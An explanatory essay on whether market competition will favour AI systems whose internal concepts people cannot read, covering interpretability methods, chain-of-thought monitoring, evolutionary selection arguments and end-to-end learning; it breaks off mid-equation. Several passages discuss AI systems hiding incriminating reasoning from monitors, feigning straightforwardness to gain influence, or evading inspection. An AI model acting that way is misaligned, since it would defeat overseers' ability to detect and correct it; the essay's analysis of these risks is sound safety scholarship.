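# Whether Competition Will Select for AI Systems Whose Internal Concepts Humans Cannot Read

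## What it means for people to read an AI system's concepts

An AI system is legible to the degree that people, with the tools they have, can read the internal concepts and steps by which it reaches its output. Ordinary software is legible to its makers because they wrote its rules. For a neural network, engineers instead set up a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes those numbers until the outputs are good. If even the developer can read little of the result, the system is opaque. AI companies compete mostly on what their systems can do and what they cost, and the question is whether this competition will favour opaque systems, including ones that represent the world in ways people cannot follow.

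Informed people disagree about the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could take away the insight that written reasoning now gives into AI systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September 2026 that the reasoning of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In December, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

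By contrast, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei bet strongly that interpretability, the research methods for reading a trained model, would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems within five to ten years. Amodei, who runs the OpenAI rival Anthropic, also said the company would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that need reasons for decisions. If that works, a firm can win customers by making models that people can read.

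People disagree about this partly because some of the facts aren't known yet, and partly because they use "unreadable" for trade secrets, unsolved research problems and limits on human understanding. Telling these apart requires some background on what there is to read inside an AI system.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, the vector at the first layer holds little more than which token it came from. After the last layer, the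 model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to give "Austin" a high score. Amodei describes the steps that Anthropic's researchers found the model takes to get there. A pattern of numbers for Dallas activates a pattern for Texas, and the Texas pattern together with "capital" activates Austin. The pattern for Texas is a representation, meaning a pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for something. A representation that the model uses repeatedly is an internal concept.

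The model learned the Texas step in training; nobody at Anthropic put it there. Training starts with the model's adjustable numbers set at random. The software compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, works out which small change to each number would have reduced the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this on more text. The procedure doesn't specify what any number should stand for, and it accepts any arrangement that lowers the error. Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's line that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species and puts up a trellis.

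### Why one neuron takes part in many concepts

Researchers call each number in a layer a neuron, and a model's concepts would be easier to read if each neuron had one meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would respond only to the colour red and another only to a dog's snout. Some neurons in image models do behave like that, but they seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names.

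A leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of numbers and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to draw. They gave it five features to store in two dimensions. (A feature, in this literature, is roughly a property of the input that the network represents.) If feature $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the layer holds the sum

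$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_5 w_5.$$

When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

When two neurons represent five features as directions in a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so anyone who reads along one direction picks up about 0.31 of a neighbour's strength by mistake. The error from each of the two more distant directions is about −0.81. A filter that sets negative values to zero removes the negative errors, and a small threshold can remove the positive ones, provided that only one feature is present at a time. The packing is therefore worthwhile when features are rare, because rare features seldom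 occur together. Each neuron takes part in at least four of the five features, so someone who looked at the neurons one by one would find a mixture of features in each. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues said it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also look mixed without any crowding, because the network's directions may sit at an angle to the neurons. Either way, a mixed neuron is weak evidence that the concepts are unreadable, since researchers need to look for directions rather than individual neurons.

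Researchers look for directions with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's numbers as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet holds a billion, the 30 million would be about 3% of the total.

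### The written reasoning and the internal numbers

People can read a system's concepts in its internal numbers and in its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. Overseers also have other evidence, such as what an agent does on a computer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A system can therefore be fairly monitorable without being legible. For example, a supervisor who sees an agent deleting backups does not need to know its concepts to stop it.

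The chain of thought is the easier place to read, and the reason lies in the layers. Within the processing of one token, information moves only upwards, from early layers to late ones. To send a late result back to an early layer, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom. The stack has a fixed height, so any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain. And because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, they tend to use the text roughly as people use language. (Latent reasoning, which carries the intermediate steps in internal numbers and does not write them as text, would take away this bottleneck. The experts whom UK AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether it will take over.)

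A model's chain of thought is useful for monitoring it in practice. OpenAI's researchers found in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that a monitor did far better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper on the same kind of evaluation, adds that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

Still, the text is only partial evidence of the model's internal computation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part remains in the model's layers. They add that a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings that people can't decode, though they think current models don't do this by default.

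*Verbalizable Representations* gives a small example of a model representing concepts it does not write. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It counted to five. They used a tool that estimates which words each internal vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. As the count went on, the tool returned "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" appeared in the instruction or the answer.

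Even this tool reaches only part of the model, and most features lie outside that part. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked it, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost much of its ability to reason in steps. In its basic form, the tool outputs a ranking of single vocabulary tokens, so a concept without a word of its own can show up only as several words that approximate it. The tool is well suited to finding concepts that people already have, so its successes are poor evidence about concepts that people lack.

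### Concealed, untranslated, untranslatable

Suppose a bank buys a neural network that scores loan applications. The network has an internal direction, feature 4127, that nobody at the bank has a name for. It is strongly active for one applicant in fifty, and it lowers those applicants' scores.

The vendor may know what the feature represents. Its engineers may have found that it picks out people whose income arrives in a few large payments a year, and told no one. In that case the feature is *concealed*, and a contract or court order could force the vendor to disclose it within a day. Such concealment is common among AI companies, and they can end it by giving outsiders access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, who are to receive model checkpoints (saved copies of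 the network), source code and training data according to their needs. This access puts outsiders in the same position as the developer, so if OpenAI's own staff cannot read a feature, an assessor with the same checkpoint faces the same problem.

Or perhaps the vendor doesn't know what feature 4127 means either, because nobody has studied it or somebody has studied it with the wrong tool. The feature is then *untranslated*. After three months, an analyst works out that irregular income lowers the score only when rent is due shortly before a payment arrives. Lenders had no word for that combination, so it is a foreign concept, meaning one without an existing human counterpart, but a loan officer could learn it in five minutes. Elhage and colleagues allow for such cases when they discuss what should count as a feature. They write that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, learned some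 chemical structure that helps to predict folding, people might well not understand it at first.

Concepts are harder to read when the tool doesn't suit the way a model represents them. Shi and colleagues review studies in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle in their internal numbers. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find single straight directions, so they can break a curved shape like this into many local pieces. An analyst may then describe one piece correctly but miss the overall shape.

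The last possibility is that feature 4127 depends on several hundred entries in the applicant's file, in combinations that no shorter description captures. Suppose the vendor has published everything and good researchers have studied the feature for years, but every description anyone proposes predicts it badly. If no description short enough for a person to understand would predict it better, the feature is *untranslatable*.

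The bank cannot tell an untranslatable feature from one that nobody has translated yet. A failed attempt at translation proves little, since the next tool may do better. Anyone who claims that people cannot understand a concept therefore needs to explain why every adequate description of it would be too long or too complicated to learn. Translations also vary in accuracy, and a sentence that predicts the feature correctly nine times in ten may be enough for a loan officer but not for a court.

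### Accuracy, open weights and explanations after the fact

People can't judge how well the loan model works just from whether they can read its concepts. Feature 4127 might predict defaults better than anything a human underwriter uses, even if people have no name for it. Amodei gives a scientific example in which AI has improved the prediction of DNA and protein sequence data, but people often find the predicted patterns hard to understand and gain no biological insight from them. Conversely, a one-page scorecard that anyone can follow may be wrong about half its applicants.

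Publishing a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, ends one kind of concealment and lets many more people try to interpret the model. This is useful, but it does not make the model legible, because the weights are billions of numbers without labels.

The most harmful mistake is to confuse legibility with a plausible after-the-fact explanation. Suppose the bank asks why an applicant failed, and a separate program gives her high debt relative to her income as the reason. Her debt may really be high, and the explanation may sound right to everyone involved, even though the score depended on feature 4127.

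Experiments show how easily people accept such accounts. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected the sentences that scored highest on one of BERT's internal numbers and asked annotators whether the sentences had something in common. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets collected using random directions, which there was no reason to think BERT used for anything. They found a pattern in only 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences near each other in BERT's space really are alike, along almost any direction. One internal number received three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections of text. The samples were small (25 internal numbers and 33 random directions)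 and the researchers gave no margins of error, but the rates for internal numbers and random directions are so close that a convincing description alone is almost no evidence of what the network uses.

Changing a feature inside the model and measuring the effect gives better evidence. In the loan model, an engineer could set feature 4127 to its average value, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the applicant's score rises. If it does, and changing the debt-to-income ratio hardly affects the score, the program's explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

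The same doubt applies to a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to write it out. If the model could do a task without writing, the text may be a commentary on an answer that its layers had already produced. Researchers can test for this by altering a step in the text and checking whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the text probably had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

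## When competition selects for unreadable systems

The claim that competition favours opaque AI systems is an argument about selection. It has four premises:

1. AI systems differ in how legible they are.
2. Some systems earn more money, or win more contests, than others.
3. Developers copy the systems that do well, so later systems resemble them.
4. The systems that do well tend to be the opaque ones.

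If all four premises are true, the share of opaque systems will grow even if no developer wants opacity. The first two are hard to dispute. The third is slightly stronger than it looks, because it requires developers to copy the opacity along with the success. A competitor of the vendor in the loan example could find out what feature 4127 represents and add a line about irregular income to its one-page scorecard, copying some of the accuracy without the opacity. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which evolutionary theory can't settle because it depends on how much legibility costs developers and how much it earns them.

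### Two arguments from selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so products can meet them too. For example, Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three. Developers adapt models to different needs, they reuse architectures and data even when they train a new model from scratch, and users adopt accurate and efficient systems faster.

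His main conclusion is about selfishness, though, and opacity plays a smaller part. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it will do better whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed, and companies will copy it.

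Hendrycks treats opacity as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. He points to the field's move from hand-written rules to deep learning, which improved performance but left people with less insight into how the systems decide. He grants that developers have some economic incentives for safety but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control over the internals. The move to deep learning is real, but it is a single change from one family of methods to another, so we can't infer from it whether the next improvement will also make systems less legible.

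Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes people losing control to AI gradually, as systems pursue easily measured goals, and then perhaps abruptly, as influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended. He argues that training could select for influence-seeking. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, since a good score is a way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such policies. But he notes that training changes policies gradually, so it may produce one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to raise a policy's score.

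In Christiano's account, people need to understand a system's reasoning to tell influence-seeking policies from straightforward ones. He argues that overseers can suppress influence-seekers only if they know something the influence-seekers don't. If overseers simply give more power to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes an influence-seeker's best strategy. He suggests that avoiding end-to-end optimisation (training a system as a whole, without intermediate steps that people specify) may help, because people would understand more of the reasoning that emerges. Selection therefore favours influence-seeking, and opacity matters because it lets that selection go unnoticed.

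One reader of the essay expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which would prevent much of the gradual loss of understanding that Christiano describes. If so, legibility could rise along with capability. Another argued that the most influential systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. A third pointed to an AI in a boat-racing game whose reward function favoured picking up power-ups. The AI collected them and didn't finish the race, although an influence-seeker should have raced properly to win its developers' trust. This reader considered the answer that the AI couldn't have tried to fool its developers because it had no representation of them, but doubted that this would change the result.

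### What training, developers and buyers each select

Christiano observes that his worry doesn't depend on whether the trial and error happens in gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's numbers), in engineers' tweaking, or across an economy, but where it happens makes a large difference to legibility.

Training keeps whichever circuits (groups of connected computations inside a network) lower the error, whether or not people can read them. It kept Feature 4127 because the feature helped to predict defaults. A developer can add a penalty for unreadable circuits, but training will then favour circuits that avoid the penalty, and these may not be easier to understand.

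Developers may train a dozen versions of the loan model and select the design with the best accuracy for its cost. Although training doesn't directly reward legibility, developers have a direct interest in it because they will have to find out why the model rejects applicants it should accept. They may prefer a slightly less accurate design that they can repair in a day.

Buyers and states select products, and most never look at the internals. The bank compares default rates, prices and the chance that a regulator will object, and a defence ministry wants to know which system wins. If they ask for an explanation, a vendor can supply a plausible one after the fact, which may have nothing to do with feature 4127. A market can therefore reward products that come with explanations while training keeps producing circuits that nobody can read. What customers say they want is weak evidence about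 whether those circuits will be readable.

### Three routes to opacity

Opacity can be a by-product of capability. For example, a vendor might replace its scorecard with a neural network because the network predicts better, and the network happens to be unreadable. In this case, competition favors opacity only while the models that predict best are unreadable. That would change if someone found a readable model that predicted equally well, or a tool that made the network readable with little effort.

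Opacity can also spread because nobody selects against it. If two designs predict equally well and cost the same, but only one is legible, a vendor that doesn't check for legibility will in effect choose between them at random. Many such choices will probably lead towards opacity, because designs that humans can read are likely to be a small share of the designs that work. But this pressure is weak, so a modest reward for legibility would reverse it.

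Finally, some organizations may deliberately want a system to be unreadable. A vendor may not want competitors to copy its model, and an army may not want an enemy to predict its drones. Keeping the system secret from outsiders is usually enough for both, though, and a vendor is worse off if it doesn't understand its own model. It has a reason to prefer a model that even its own engineers can't read mainly when knowing more could hurt it, for example if a court would punish it for a defect it knew about but not for one it couldn't have found.

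Inspection itself can produce a version of this last route. If inspectors remove every system whose harmful plans they can read, any harmful systems that remain will have plans the inspectors can't read. Hendrycks argues that AIs able to hide selfish plans are less likely to be switched off, so the ability becomes more common over time. He also draws on the biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed that people evolved self-deception because it is easier to hide a truth from others if you have hidden it from yourself. An AI that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was safe would pass even a perfect lie detector.

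The remedy depends on why systems become unreadable. Cheaper interpretability tools help when unreadability is a by-product, and routine measurement helps when it results from neglect. Neither does much about a developer who would rather not know. Where inspection itself selects for unreadable systems, developers have to avoid training on the inspection results, or they will train systems to pass the inspection.

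### Breeders can work without understanding

The main published objection to Hendrycks is that people control which AI systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the breeding of dogs. Dog populations meet Lewontin's conditions, and yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds, because an aggressive dog often doesn't get to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. They argue that Hendrycks needs blind selection for his conclusion but establishes only the minimal conditions, which breeding also satisfies. Hendrycks had set the distinction aside in an appendix as having little theoretical importance in biology. They agree about the biology but think the distinction makes all the difference to what traits AIs will have. (They do share his fear about AIs that "go feral" and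 copy themselves without supervision.)

The distinction has since gained some support. Boudry reports in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have separated "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

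The objection is strong against the claim about selfishness but much weaker against the claim about opacity, because a breeder can improve an animal without understanding it. When Boudry and Friederich consider whether opacity would make the selection of AIs blind, they answer that breeders worked for most of history without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance, and that things sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. They also quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". If AI developers select on benchmark scores and sales, they can likewise get what they select for, generation after generation, from systems that nobody can read.

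Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer, and their best example is aviation. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, regulators set standards, and a company that neglects safety can lose its reputation or go out of business. They cite the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Passengers can see a crash, but a bank can't see that its loan model uses an untranslated feature unless the feature causes a loss that somebody traces back to it. The aviation example therefore suggests that competition will favour legibility only to the extent that buyers notice legibility or its effects.

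The economist Tyler Cowen complained more generally, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), that Hendrycks offered no formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He wanted a model in which people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them and can offer contracts that reward good work. He thought that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

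### A simple model of the opaque share

A small model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Let $x$ be the share of AI use that goes to opaque systems. Let $t$ be the legibility tax, expressed as the extra yearly growth that a system gets when its developer doesn't pay to keep it legible. Legible systems have gains of their own. Let $d$ be what the developer gains from easier debugging, $s$ the gain from steering and inspection, and $r$ the gain from access to buyers in regulated industries, all in the same units. Then

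$$\frac{dx}{dt_{\text{years}}} = x(1-x)(t - d - s - r).$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ reflects the fact that selection requires variation. If 99% of systems are already opaque, few legible ones are left to displace, so the opaque share changes slowly. The sign of the bracketed term determines whether that share rises or falls. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how traits change in frequency, as the formal basis for his conditions. The formula here is a special case of that equation, which holds if each system is either opaque or not and passes that trait on unchanged to its successors.

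The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. If $t = 0.40$, the gains total 0.10, and the opaque share starts at 10%, then the ratio of opaque to legible use starts at 1 to 9 and grows at a rate of 0.30 a year. The opaque share reaches 50% when that ratio has grown ninefold, which takes $\ln 9 / 0.30$, or about 7.3 years. After 20 years the share is about 98%. If the gains total 0.45 instead, the growth rate is −0.05 and the opaque share shrinks, but slowly, because the margin is small. It would still be about 6% after ten years, and a fall from 50% to 10% would take about 44 years.

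The tax $t$ has to be measured in units of growth, so a legible model that costs 40% more to run doesn't necessarily have $t = 0.40$. If buyers care little about running costs, they might barely change their purchases, and $t$ could be 0.05. Buyers who run the model a billion times a day might all leave within months. Estimating the tax from an engineering experiment therefore also requires an estimate of how buyers respond.

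The model also treats AI as one market. Suppose 30% of use is in regulated industries, where the gains from legibility total 0.45, and the rest is in advertising and games, where they total 0.10. With a tax of 0.40, legible systems would slowly take over the regulated industries and disappear from the others, leaving 70% of use opaque in the long run. Applying the formula to the average gain, about 0.21, would wrongly predict that legible systems disappear everywhere. Whether this split is a good outcome depends on where the dangerous uses are.

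Incidents can change $r$ suddenly. Suppose the opaque share grows for five years with gains of 0.10 and reaches 33%. Then a lender's model turns out to have rejected thousands of people because of a fault that nobody could read, and new rules raise the total gains to 0.45. The opaque share starts to fall at once, but it takes another 30 years to get back to 10%. A late rule needs to be much stronger than an early one to reverse the growth that has already happened.

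Buyers may also be unable to observe a gain. Let the total of 0.45 consist of 0.10 from debugging, 0.15 from steering and inspection, and 0.20 from regulated buyers. If customers can't tell real steering from a good demonstration, they won't pay extra for it, and $s$ drops out of the developer's accounts. The remaining gains are 0.30 and opacity wins, going from 10% to 50% in about 22 years. (Benefits that spill over to rivals drop out of the accounts in the same way.)

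The tax will change over time. If interpretability tools improve so that $t$ falls steadily from 0.40 to zero over eight years, while the gains stay at 0.10, the opaque share peaks at about 21% in the sixth year and then declines. If the tax instead rises as models grow, the opaque share rises faster than in the first example. Measuring the tax on only one generation of models can't show which of these is happening.

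The last omission may be the most important. The full Price equation has a second term for differences between a system and its successors, which the simple model sets to zero. If every developer's new model is a little less legible than the one it replaces, opacity rises across the industry even if no one's market share changes. Looking only at whether opaque products outcompete legible ones would miss this increase.

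### Machines that promote their own kind

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) provides the kind of model Cowen asked for. In the model, firms maximise profit, consumers buy what they want, and prices adjust until every market clears. The result is still disastrous if buyers can't see exactly what the machines do.

The model economy has machines, a fixed supply of electricity, and consumption goods. Each firm runs one machine and uses it up in production. If the firm buys $e$ units of electricity, it produces $f(e)$ units of output, each of which can become either a new machine or a consumption good. The AI in the machine decides the split. An AI of type $h$ turns the first $h$ units into new machines, each with a copy of its own software, and the rest into consumption goods. People can't rewrite the software, but they control how much electricity each machine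 gets, so they can unplug it.

The efficient type is $h = 1$. Such a machine replaces itself once, and everything else it makes goes to people. Now suppose that a copying error produces a few machines with $h = 1.2$. Each makes 0.2 extra machines and 0.2 fewer consumption goods. Ely and Szentes consider three cases to determine whether this type will spread.

If everyone can read every machine's type, each type can have its own price, and the price of machines with $h$ above 1 can be zero. A firm that owns one then earns nothing by selling its copies, so it buys less electricity, and the machine makes at most one copy of itself. The efficient economy is stable at these prices. But perfect transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome. Ely and Szentes also describe an equilibrium in which all types sell at the same price although everyone can tell them apart, and the self-promoting machines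 spread.

If nobody can read a machine's type, all machines have the same price and get the same electricity, so any type above 1 outgrows the efficient type. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The most realistic case lies in between. Buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines a firm produced, equal to the true number plus an error between $-a$ and $a$. A signal above $1 + a$ gives a self-promoting machine away. Even if the market scraps all its copies whenever that happens, its line grows in each generation by a factor of at least

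$$h \cdot G(1 + a - h),$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the error, so that $G(1 + a - h)$ is the probability that the signal looks normal.

Suppose the error is never larger than 0.1 and small errors are the most common, with probabilities that fall off in a straight line on both sides. A machine with $h = 1.05$ is detected 12.5% of the time. Its line is multiplied each generation by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so scrapping is enough to contain it. A machine with $h = 1.01$ is detected only 0.5% of the time, and its line grows by about 0.5% per generation. For small distortions, the number of extra copies is proportional to the distortion and the risk of detection to its square, so a small enough distortion always lets a line grow. Ely and Szentes use this to prove that any imperfection in monitoring makes the efficient economy unstable, and that the economy without consumption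 is again the only stable one.

This proof requires the probability of an error to fall gradually to zero at the limits. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the risk of detection would grow in proportion to the distortion, and five times as fast as the number of extra copies, so the step showing that small distortions can enter would fail. The theorem also covers only which economies last, not how fast they change. In the example, the most successful distortion doubles in about 140 generations, or about 14,000 if monitoring is ten times as precise. If a generation of machines takes a year, regulators would have plenty of time to notice.

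The assumption that machines copy their own software onto whatever they build also matters a lot. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Developers choose which weights to copy, and they can go back to an earlier version if the new one turns out badly. Ely and Szentes anticipate this objection by pointing out that developers already use AI to train AI, and they treat self-copying as a simplified version of this. The more of that work people hand over to AI, the better the assumption fits.

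The model treats transparency as a fixed property of the whole economy. No machine is more readable than another, and no firm can spend money to make its machines more legible or lose customers because they aren't. The trait that spreads is self-promotion, so the model doesn't support the premise that opaque systems do better. It does show how a market can fail to reward legibility even when a lot depends on it. Suppose buyers can't read the machines, and a machine sells for the same price as a consumption good. A firm that owns a machine with $h = 1.01$ then loses nothing, because it sells the extra copies for as much as it would have got for the goods. It has no reason to pay to find out what type of machine it has, even though the spread of such machines eventually leaves people with nothing to consume.

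## How end-to-end learning displaced hand-designed steps

Engineers in several fields have built systems with hand-designed intermediate steps, then built end-to-end systems for the same job and compared their performance. These comparisons are the closest we have to a direct test of whether competition favours opaque systems. The best-known summary is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods built on human knowledge.

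### The bitter lesson and its critics

Sutton argues that researchers usually work as if they will only ever have today's computers, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into the system. This helps at first, but then progress levels off. As computation gets much cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, perform better. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did more computation. Computer vision researchers later replaced their hand-designed features with neural networks.

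Sutton does not write about legibility, and in one of his examples the winning system stayed partly readable. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won through deep search, but it judged positions using features that grandmasters had handcrafted, so people could still read its evaluation. Of the two methods Sutton favors, search and learning, learning is the one that threatens legibility. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says that researchers should build in only the methods for finding this complexity. If he is right, a designer who insists on steps that people can write down will leave out much of what the system needs.

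The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that the human contribution had moved elsewhere. Image-labelling networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, which a network would otherwise need far more computation to learn. Networks can fail when they lack other knowledge. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, a mistake no person makes, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks expected the reply that larger training sets would fix this, and he counted the labour of making and labelling them as another way of building knowledge in. He wanted researchers to compare all the resources each approach uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

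Brooks argues persuasively that a lot of human design goes into these systems, but most of that design doesn't make them readable to humans. Engineers can build a network to detect the same patterns everywhere in a picture without specifying which patterns it detects. If a separate stage worked out the true colour of each object, they would know what its output meant. One reader of Brooks's post thought the difficulty was encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones, and saw no obvious way to do it.

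The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's history and asks which problems it covers. Translation and chess are good test cases because developers measured the gains and the dates of rivals' responses are known.

### Translation: from phrase tables to vectors

Before 2016, the best public translation services were phrase-based. The software divided a sentence into words and short phrases, looked them up in a table of possible translations with probabilities, and assembled the most likely combination. Software had also compiled the table from existing translations, but its entries were ordinary words, so an engineer who saw a bad translation could look for the entry that had caused it.

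*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that replaced the hand-designed steps. One part turns the sentence into a list of vectors, and a second writes the translation from them, one token at a time. A third part, called attention, computes how much each position in the original should contribute to the next token. Wu and colleagues warn that the resulting alignments are unstable when the network is deep, so attention may not be a readable successor to the phrase table, even though it seems to show which word translates which.

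"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" (2016) reports that the neural system cut translation errors by about 60% compared with the phrase-based system. "Errors" here means the gap between a system's score and a human translator's, not the number of wrong words. Human raters scored translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.885, the neural system 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the neural system closed nearly 88% of the gap. From Chinese to English it closed 60%. The test for each language pair used 500 isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and the researchers left longer and harder texts for later.

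Translation systems that used phrase tables were more legible than neural systems, and at first they were also the better products. Wu and colleagues say that earlier neural systems were slower and less accurate, handled rare words badly, and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. The phrase-table systems became the worse products only after researchers had fixed these faults and Google had built chips that ran the neural network quickly.

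The industry then switched quickly, though academics were slightly ahead of Google. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that Edinburgh's networks won or tied for first in 7 of 8 translation directions at an annual contest, among entries that used only the organisers' training data. A year later, *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reported ties for first in 11 of 12. The translation company SYSTRAN described its own version in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), a month after Google's paper. Slator reports that by 3 August 2017 Facebook had moved all its translation to neural networks, covering more than 2,000 directions and 4.5 billion translations a day. The trade site TechSpot still called Facebook a bit late, because Google and Microsoft had started in 2016.

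Facebook's gain was smaller than readers might expect from Google's headline figure. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* reports an average relative improvement of 11% in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. BLEU is quick to compute, which helps developers compare designs, but a higher score doesn't always mean better translations. Wu and colleagues used extra training to raise their BLEU score on English to French from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left that training out when they tested the system on Google's own data.

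### Chess: a cleaner experiment

A traditional chess program has two parts. A search looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function gives each resulting position a number. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the evaluation in Stockfish, the open-source program that had won the main engine championship in 2016. It measured features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results:

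$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s).$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in position $s$. A player could read the terms one by one to see why Stockfish rated a position highly.

Silver and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, replaced all of this with AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and produces an estimate $v$ of the result and a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for the next move. It starts with random numbers and plays against itself. After each game, training changes the network's numbers $\theta$ to reduce

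$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

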